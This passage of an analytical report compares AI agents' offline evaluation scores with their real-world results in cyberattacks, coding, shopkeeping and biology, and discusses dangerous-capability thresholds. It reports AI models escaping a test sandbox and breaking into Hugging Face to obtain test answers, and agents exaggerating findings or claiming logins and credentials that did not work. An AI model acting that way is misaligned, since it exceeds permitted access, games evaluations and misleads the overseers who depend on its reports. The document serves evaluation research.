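The model succeeded in all twelve attacks on this range, so even allowing for chance, its true success rate there is probably at least 74%. But these attacks were all on one network, so they show that the model is consistent but not that it would succeed against a variety of networks. Testing on a single network can also make progress look more sudden than it is, because a model slightly too weak for that network fails every time, while a slightly stronger one may succeed every time if it has enough time to recover from its mistakes.

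A more varied set of tests found a large but partial improvement between the same two generations. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on scenarios requiring a complete attack rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 isolated tasks at least once. That result is higher than 59% partly because succeeding once in several attempts is an easier standard than an average. In a third set of tests, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level of difficulty.

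Several features of Zero Energy made the agents' task easier than attacking a well-run company would be. The most serious was a misconfigured router. The designers had meant the agents to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the router let them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since the agent did not have to steal particular data or remain in the network unnoticed.

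AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of the public versions could do. This was the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. But the risk from a public release depends on whether the safeguards hold.

Other differences could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy is small, runs entirely on the company's own machines and has no real users, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. A larger, more cluttered network would take longer to search, but might also contain old, forgotten systems that are easy to break into. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Even without a more realistic test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the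 UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### Hardening, detection and response

The word "defended" covers three different things. Hardening removes weaknesses before an attack, for example by installing updates and restricting access. Automated detection notices suspicious activity and may block it according to fixed rules. Response means that a person or an AI system investigates the alarm and acts while the attack is under way, for instance by disconnecting a machine. The tests covered different combinations of these:

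| Test | Hardening | Automated detection | Response | Attacking models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None | None | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and older models |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Varied, with more added by the defender | Yes, on the two larger networks | AI | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AgentCyberRange | Varied | On some networks | AI, on selected networks | GPT-5.5 and five others |
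| Zero Energy | Strong, with some gaps | Yes | None | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |

Zero Energy shows that the newest models can overcome substantial hardening and automated detection together. It doesn't show how much either slowed the attack, because AISI's earlier ranges differ in too many other ways to serve as a baseline. Rerunning Zero Energy with endpoint protection switched off would give an estimate of its effect.

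The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* both hardened the network and responded to the attack. On the two smaller networks, hardening probably accounted for most of the defenders' effect, since they had finished it before the attacker would normally have captured anything. The clearest case of successful response is one run on the healthcare and government network, where the Opus defender detected and contained the attacker within 48 minutes. Testers could separate the two effects by comparing a defender that hardens the network and is then removed with one that may act only after an alarm.

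The attacker in those experiments, Opus 4.6, was also much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. It completed half of The Last Ones on average and never finished it, so its defeats are poor evidence that an AI defender would stop GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender might do better with a model as strong as the attacker's, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect. However, they tested equal models only with Opus 4.6, and the attacker still won at the technology company.

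Defenders' responses could matter a great deal if long attacks raise alarms. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of detecting and expelling an intruder, in line with the earlier model of detection risk. An attack would then escape detection 45% of the time if it took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 11% of the time if it took 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but the slower one would succeed about a quarter as often. The 5% figure is illustrative, and an agent might work more quietly or quickly in response to monitoring.

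None of the four tests included a human security team, and such teams vary widely. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how red teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who attack organisations with their permission, gained control of the central network at two operators of critical infrastructure. Only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and even that did not keep the attackers out. A test without defenders therefore overstates an agent's chances against an alert organisation, but may be fairly accurate for one that doesn't notice its alarms.

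## What deployed agents and real incidents show

In live use, agents have translated large programs into new languages, run a small shop and broken into a company's network. These cases include the real customers, cluttered systems and defenders that sandboxes leave out. However, reports of them rarely include the number of failed attempts, and people usually did some of the work. They are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often agents would succeed alone.

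### Two trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how much AI tools helped developers working on open-source projects. According to the study's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, so the developers could not save the easiest ones for it. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

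Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, and it measured people's speed rather than an agent's success at whole tasks. But the developers' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about other evidence from live use, because much of it consists of users' own impressions.

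METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If, for example, AI halved the time for a third of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 17%. If the developer withheld half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would fall to 10%.

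METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say how much larger. The 20% figure in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* rests on assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time on each task.

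### How people supervise coding agents

People usually don't leave agents to work alone for long. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes in late September.

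These times are shorter than METR's 50% time horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measures how long tasks take humans, and an agent may do hours of human work in minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable but still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that the longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

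Users may well be too cautious. They may also have learned that the agent needs checking, in which case METR's offline score overstates what they can safely delegate. The steady growth fits both explanations. The staff figures favour Anthropic's explanation, that users are too cautious, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to 9% of stretches of work. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that would fail an offline test, where nobody answers its questions, may succeed in live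 use because its user answers a question or corrects a mistake.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About half were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, but this is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified them sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Live use so far has therefore mostly been work in which someone can undo a mistake, as calculations of success after retries assume. It provides little evidence about tasks that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

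### Success rates in real coding sessions

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read the records of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged how fully users got what they wanted and how well they knew the subject. When users had at least intermediate knowledge, 91% to 92% of sessions succeeded at least partly, but only 28% to 33% were full successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%.

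One could therefore honestly report a success rate of 30% or 90% for these sessions. The strict measure misses some successes, since a session that correctly explains how a program works may produce no tests or code. It can also count failures as successes, because it accepts passing tests as evidence, and maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Anthropic can't see whether anyone later used the code.

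Users with more expertise also rescued sessions more often when something had gone wrong. About 80% of these troubled sessions ended in at least partial success when the user had intermediate or better knowledge, compared with 60% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for more knowledgeable users. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, estimated value and subject, but experts may still have brought tasks that suited the agent better.

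Besides making corrections, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. In most benchmarks, the task description already specifies what the agent should do, so a user has no such decisions to make.

### A shop in a simulation and in an office

Running a shop requires an agent to make both kinds of decision for weeks. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation from the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The one person who tried it finished with about $840. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but it lost money in its worst run.

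Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. People restocked the shelves, but the agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

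The simulated customers responded to prices according to a formula and could not bargain, which probably explains part of the difference. But the two tests also used different models and products, and there was only one real shop, so they give no reliable estimate of how much the simulation overstated success. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money after the company introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, so some of the early losses came from a poor setup.

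### How agents rewrote Bun

Agents have since finished live projects much larger than the tasks in any of these tests. In May 2026, Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

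Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. But there is outside evidence that the new program works well enough for real use. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release inside an installed copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June.

Simple compounding would have made this result almost impossible. Bun had 1,448 Zig files. If the agents had a 99% chance of translating each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in two million. In fact, none of the code worked when they finished the first draft. They succeeded because Sumner had arranged for them to find and repair their errors:

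- Before the main run, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to convert common patterns, then tried the process on three files.
- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They had instructions to look for faults and could not see the reasoning of the copy that had written it.
- The Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of faulty code, reported about 1,600 errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents fixed them in about 12 hours.
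- Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions.

After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner checked that the tests were running and merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests.

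Sumner also supervised the agents as they worked. Within minutes of the start of the first large run, some agents were interfering with others' unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude change their instructions. Later, the agents began writing long comments justifying workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject them. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. A benchmark would probably have recorded some of these events as failed runs, but Sumner could correct the problems and continue.

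Even a million checks missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub took a more gradual approach to the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that would have been too expensive before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. The old and new code worked together throughout, so GitHub could keep releasing updates.

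Dividing the work this way limited how far an error could spread before somebody noticed it, though the sets of changes still averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Headlines credited the result to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), but they left out the people who reviewed the code.

In both rewrites, the old program defined what the new one should do. Most work has no such reference, and an agent designing a new product may make errors in decisions that no test covers. The rewrites are strong evidence that agents can finish very long tasks when they can check their work and undo their mistakes, but weak evidence about tasks that depend on judgement, where METR found that models still lagged.

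### ARTEMIS against professional testers

Security testers also work on live systems, where a mistake can disrupt real users. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The team built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents and a separate stage checks their findings before submission. The team gave agents and people ten hours each and scored them on the severity and technical difficulty of the weaknesses they found.

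The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. A version that used only GPT-5 beat five professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the system had sent it back to the login page.

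Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of isolated security tasks. It solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, a difference the team attributes to chance. On the live network, however, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Cybench did not reveal this gap because its tasks did not require an agent to keep track of thousands of machines for hours, so ARTEMIS had little opportunity to help. CyAgent's live result alone would have led readers to underestimate GPT-5.

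ARTEMIS had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them. When the team gave it hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten people found. In another case, working through text commands helped it get into an old server that people had given up on because their browsers refused to open its page.

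The network was real, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it at any time. The study therefore shows that agents could match most of these professionals at finding real weaknesses, but it does not show that they could have evaded a security team. The study ran each version only once, and the models are now more than a year old.

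### What AISI found in its own systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which agents looked for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy had no real users or data, but it had the same detection systems, so AISI could also see whether its monitoring noticed the agents. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

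Several models found and exploited serious flaws that AISI's engineers had not known about. One flaw let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data in five steps. A model found this route using less than £150 of computing, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Because AISI had not planted the flaws, the result is better evidence of real ability than success on a range where designers built a route for the agent to find.

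The number of reported flaws was a poor guide to the number that mattered. Models that only read the source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that other code already prevented. This method took the most human time, although it had looked like the easiest to set up. Agents that tested suspected flaws on the running system gave more reliable results.

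One commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system identified some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' access. Neither result shows whether an attack would have failed, because AISI does not report how quickly a security team would have responded. The case study also doesn't give success rates for individual models, so it can't show how often a model would find such a route.

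### Attacks that agents carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. An attacker with many targets may need only one success, so a low success rate per target does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

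The clearest case of an intrusion without a human operator began as an offline test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an agent had broken into part of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets. Over a weekend, the agent gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's AI tools helped detect the attack, and its staff contained it and found no sign that the agent had altered the public models or datasets.

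Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, with some of their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, having worked out for themselves that it might hold them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

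The incident shows that one run can raise an offline score and also reveal that other offline scores were too low. An automatic grader that checked only the answers could have credited the models with solving problems they had looked up. But to get those answers, the models broke into a real company with active defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range. That does not prove the range was harder than Hugging Face, because the stronger prototype also took part in the intrusion and OpenAI has not said which model did what.

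Hugging Face's defenders detected the agent only after it had obtained what it was looking for. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, but that familiar precautions, such as limiting what each credential can do, would still help. The same agent might therefore have failed against a more tightly restricted network.

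Isolation alone may not keep a test from affecting outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations without escaping their sandbox. They could do this because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

### Missing failures and hidden repairs

Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents and benefit from publicising a success, while a company that abandons an AI-led rewrite has little reason to report it. The Bun and Copilot projects therefore show what agents can do under good conditions, but calculating a success rate would require a list of all such projects, including those that were abandoned.

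Reports of intrusions can leave out both failed and successful attacks. A failed attack may look like ordinary background activity, so nobody records that an agent was behind it, and a successful one may go unnoticed. Even the organisation running the agent can miss what it did. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident, it found a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services.

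Users also choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and an employer has equal numbers of both, so the agent would succeed at 50% of all the work. If staff learn which kind suits the agent and give it four of those for every one of the other, its recorded success rate rises to 74%. If they also quietly fix half of its failures, 87% of the tasks end well. Only the 50% figure predicts how the agent would do if the employer gave it all the work and stopped checking.

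In METR's second trial, selection had the opposite effect because developers kept the tasks that AI helped with most out of the experiment. The direction of the error therefore depends on who chooses the tasks and why. An employer could measure the error by assigning tasks to the agent at random and saving each result before anyone edits it, which would show the effects of both task selection and human edits.

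## What the gap means for dangerous-capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Offline scores supply much of the evidence about whether a model has reached one. A score that is too high can trigger burdensome safeguards before they are needed, and one that is too low can leave a dangerous model without them. How much either error matters depends on whether the developer is trying to prove that a model has an ability or lacks it.

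### Thresholds without fixed tests

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

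The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and sets four thresholds. They cover AI systems that could:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- stand in for the few specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind
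- plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance inside an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although cyber ranges allow testers to run whole attacks. It also no longer promises an automatic pause, and commits Anthropic to delaying its models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

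No particular test triggers any of these thresholds. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one, so its policy relies on analysis and argument instead. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists evidence from experts probing the model, two trials of how much it helped people, and automated tests. Anthropic can therefore replace tests that have become too easy, but outsiders can't predict from a score what it will decide.

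Each threshold describes a whole outcome, such as a usable weapon, but most tests that are safe to run cover only part of the work. The gap between offline scores and end-to-end success therefore affects almost every threshold decision.

### Ruling a capability out or in

A developer can rule out a capability by showing that the model fails at a step every route to the outcome requires, because the model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes that step. The developer can confirm a capability only by showing that the model succeeds at the whole task under conditions close to the real ones.

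Overstated scores weaken the case that a model has crossed a threshold far more than the case that it hasn't. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate against ordinary company networks, and a model succeeds in 40% of attacks on an undefended range. If the missing defences make that score too high, the true rate could be 30% or 3%, so we can't conclude from the score that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model had scored 4%, the same error wouldn't matter, because the true rate would be even lower.

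Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. If a model scores 40% with a poor scaffold and a small budget, improving them can only strengthen the evidence that it has the ability. But a score of 4% might rise to 40% with the same improvements, which have produced smaller gains in other models. Many tests are easier than the real task and are also run with weak elicitation, so a middling score can't rule the capability in or out.

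Ruling out a capability also takes more failures than testers usually collect. If a model fails all ten of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To exclude a rate of 5% or higher at the same confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row.

In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it wrote that it could still rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but that doing so confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

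When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, calling this a precaution. Because of the model's better scores, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic science training, but nobody had shown that such people could build a weapon with it. Under this approach, a high component score is enough to trigger safeguards, and if the score overstates the danger, they come too early.

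Anthropic has been less strict about the threshold for new weapons. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The system card for Mythos 5.1 again put the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. By the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4, that uncertainty might have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

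### Virology questions and work in a laboratory

In biology, the two kinds of evidence can be far apart. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. In its 2025 results, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use this ability. People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with either several AI models or the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts took.

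The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. Only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, took the written tests. But the difference between novices with and without AI is large. The models also often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices did not get as much out of the models as they could have.

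All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions for the experiments.

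The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. So few people finished that the confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more than half the time. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis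 after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

There were clearer signs that AI helped with intermediate steps. The team tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. People who got further might have finished with more time. For a threshold, this partial progress matters more than the 5.2%, because someone planning an attack has no reason to stop after eight weeks.

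### Why the trials disagree

AISI's results look closer to those of the written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also found that models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90% better than human experts' advice.

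An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, the AI group's rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. That would still be a far larger gain than Active Site found.

The most important difference is that AISI's participants wrote a plan, while Active Site's had to carry one out. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols were feasible, but a person who has never handled the equipment may still be unable to follow them. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment.

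The models' own mistakes also mattered. On the task that required the most genetic design, they often gave Active Site's participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Similarly, AISI found that models working alone could find the separate pieces of DNA for a design but struggled to complete it, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. A test that only covered finding the pieces would have overstated the models' ability to complete a design.

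Differences between the models can't explain much, because Active Site's trial and the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues both used leading mid-2025 models from the same three developers. Refusals are also an unlikely cause. Active Site's trial ran with the developers' safety filters off, and 89.6% of participants in the other study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

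Novices' success in the laboratory is the closest of these measures to Anthropic's first threshold, which concerns people with basic training. It is little guide to the second, which concerns a well-funded team that has laboratory skills and lacks only rare expertise. Written advice may be what such a team needs, so the written tests could be the better guide there. The trial's models are also well over a year old, so its null result from 2025 can't rule out the capability in the models of December 2026. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the first threshold.

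### Whole-task tests or early warnings

One response to these results is to base thresholds on realistic tests of the whole task, which include the errors that accumulate between steps, the skills nobody thought to test separately, and the people who would use the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues conclude that assessments of biological risk need validation in physical laboratories. A developer that relied on written answers would have expected the model to help novices far more than Active Site observed.

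The argument for using component scores as early warnings is that end-to-end trials are slow and labour-intensive. If everyone in Active Site's trial had attended every session, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. The results came out in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. Anthropic's policy requires it to analyse the risks whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, so the company can't wait for a trial like this each time.

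However, a test stops giving early warning once it saturates, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to show further progress. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research. Saturated tests can no longer rule the ability out, but they also can't show how close a model is to the threshold.

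Sudden improvement is a particular problem for whole-task tests. On AISI's Zero Energy range, one model failed every run and its successors succeeded in every completed run, so a policy of waiting for the first success would have given no warning. Such jumps are likely on long tasks because gains in per-step accuracy compound. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% on each of 32 steps turns an agent that would probably fail ten attempts in a row into one that usually succeeds.

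Testers can reduce the surprise by recording how far each failed attempt got and by using whole tasks of varying difficulty. In Irregular's more varied scenarios, the older model from the Zero Energy test already succeeded 27% of the time. Testers could also get a warning from component scores, but only if they knew which steps were limiting the agent's success.

An agent's failures when working alone are weaker evidence of safety if people can fill its gaps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. Alone, it succeeds 3.3% of the time. If a specialist who is 90% reliable handles the fifth step, the pair succeeds 59% of the time. A whole-task test without people would make the agent look almost harmless, while scores for each step would show that it is reliable on four and needs help only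 with the fifth.

People can also make results worse, as they did when novices scored lower than the models they were using, so a developer can't assume that adding a person always raises the risk. The most informative test pairs the model with the kind of person the threshold describes. For new weapons, that is an expert team rather than undergraduates.

The strongest reason to repeat realistic tests is that defenders improve. A component score for finding software flaws doesn't change when companies install updates or hire more security staff, but the success rate of real attacks does. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers. AISI's agents, for example, found serious flaws in AISI's own platform before an attacker did. A whole-task test that leaves out such defenders will overstate the threat to organisations that have them. But an attacker can use a new model on the day of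 its release, while repairs take time, so a developer should not count on defences that aren't yet in place.

Neither component tests nor tests of the whole task are enough for every decision. Developers can use component scores to show that a model lacks a necessary skill, and a rise in those scores to decide when to begin a slower, more realistic test. Success on the whole task is much better evidence that the ability exists and of how much harm it could cause. But a developer that waits for that success before preparing safeguards may not have them ready in time.

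### A 5% success rate across many targets

An attacker who can try many targets may do serious damage with an agent that usually fails. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into each of 100 companies, independently of the others, and each attempt costs $400. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. On average, the attacker breaks into five companies for $40,000, or $8,000 each. Yet a developer who tested the same agent ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

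Now suppose that each attempt carries a 2% risk that something ends the whole campaign before that attempt succeeds, such as the model's developer closing the attacker's account. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of ending the campaign, a 4.9% chance of a break-in, and a 93.1% chance of an ordinary failure, after which the attacker moves on. With so many targets, the chance that a break-in comes before the campaign ends is almost exactly 4.9/(4.9 + 2), or 71%.

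| Risk per attempt that the campaign ends | At least one break-in | Average number of break-ins | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 5.0 | $40,000 |
| 2% | 71% | 2.1 | $17,300 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.2 | $2,000 |

Stopping campaigns works much better here than making each target somewhat harder to attack. If better defences halved the success rate against each target to 2.5% but nobody could stop the campaign, the attacker would still have a 92% chance of at least one break-in. The average number of break-ins would fall by half, so the defences would still protect some companies.

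How much an overstated score matters depends on the harm in question. If an offline test put the success rate at 20% when it was really 5%, and there were no risk of being stopped, the developer would expect 20 break-ins in 100 attempts instead of five. That is a serious error if the damage grows with the number of victims. But the chance of at least one break-in would be close to 100% either way, so the error wouldn't change a decision based on the risk of a single catastrophic success. With a 20% risk of being stopped at each attempt, the overstatement matters for both kinds of harm, because it raises the estimated chance of at least one break-in from 17% to 44%.

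The calculation also assumes that the outcomes for different targets are independent. If all 100 companies use the same software, the 5% might instead be the chance that the agent finds a flaw in it. The attacker would then have a 95% chance of breaking into none of them and a 5% chance of breaking into all of them. The average is still five break-ins, but the risk is very different, and repeated tests on a single network would not show which case applies.

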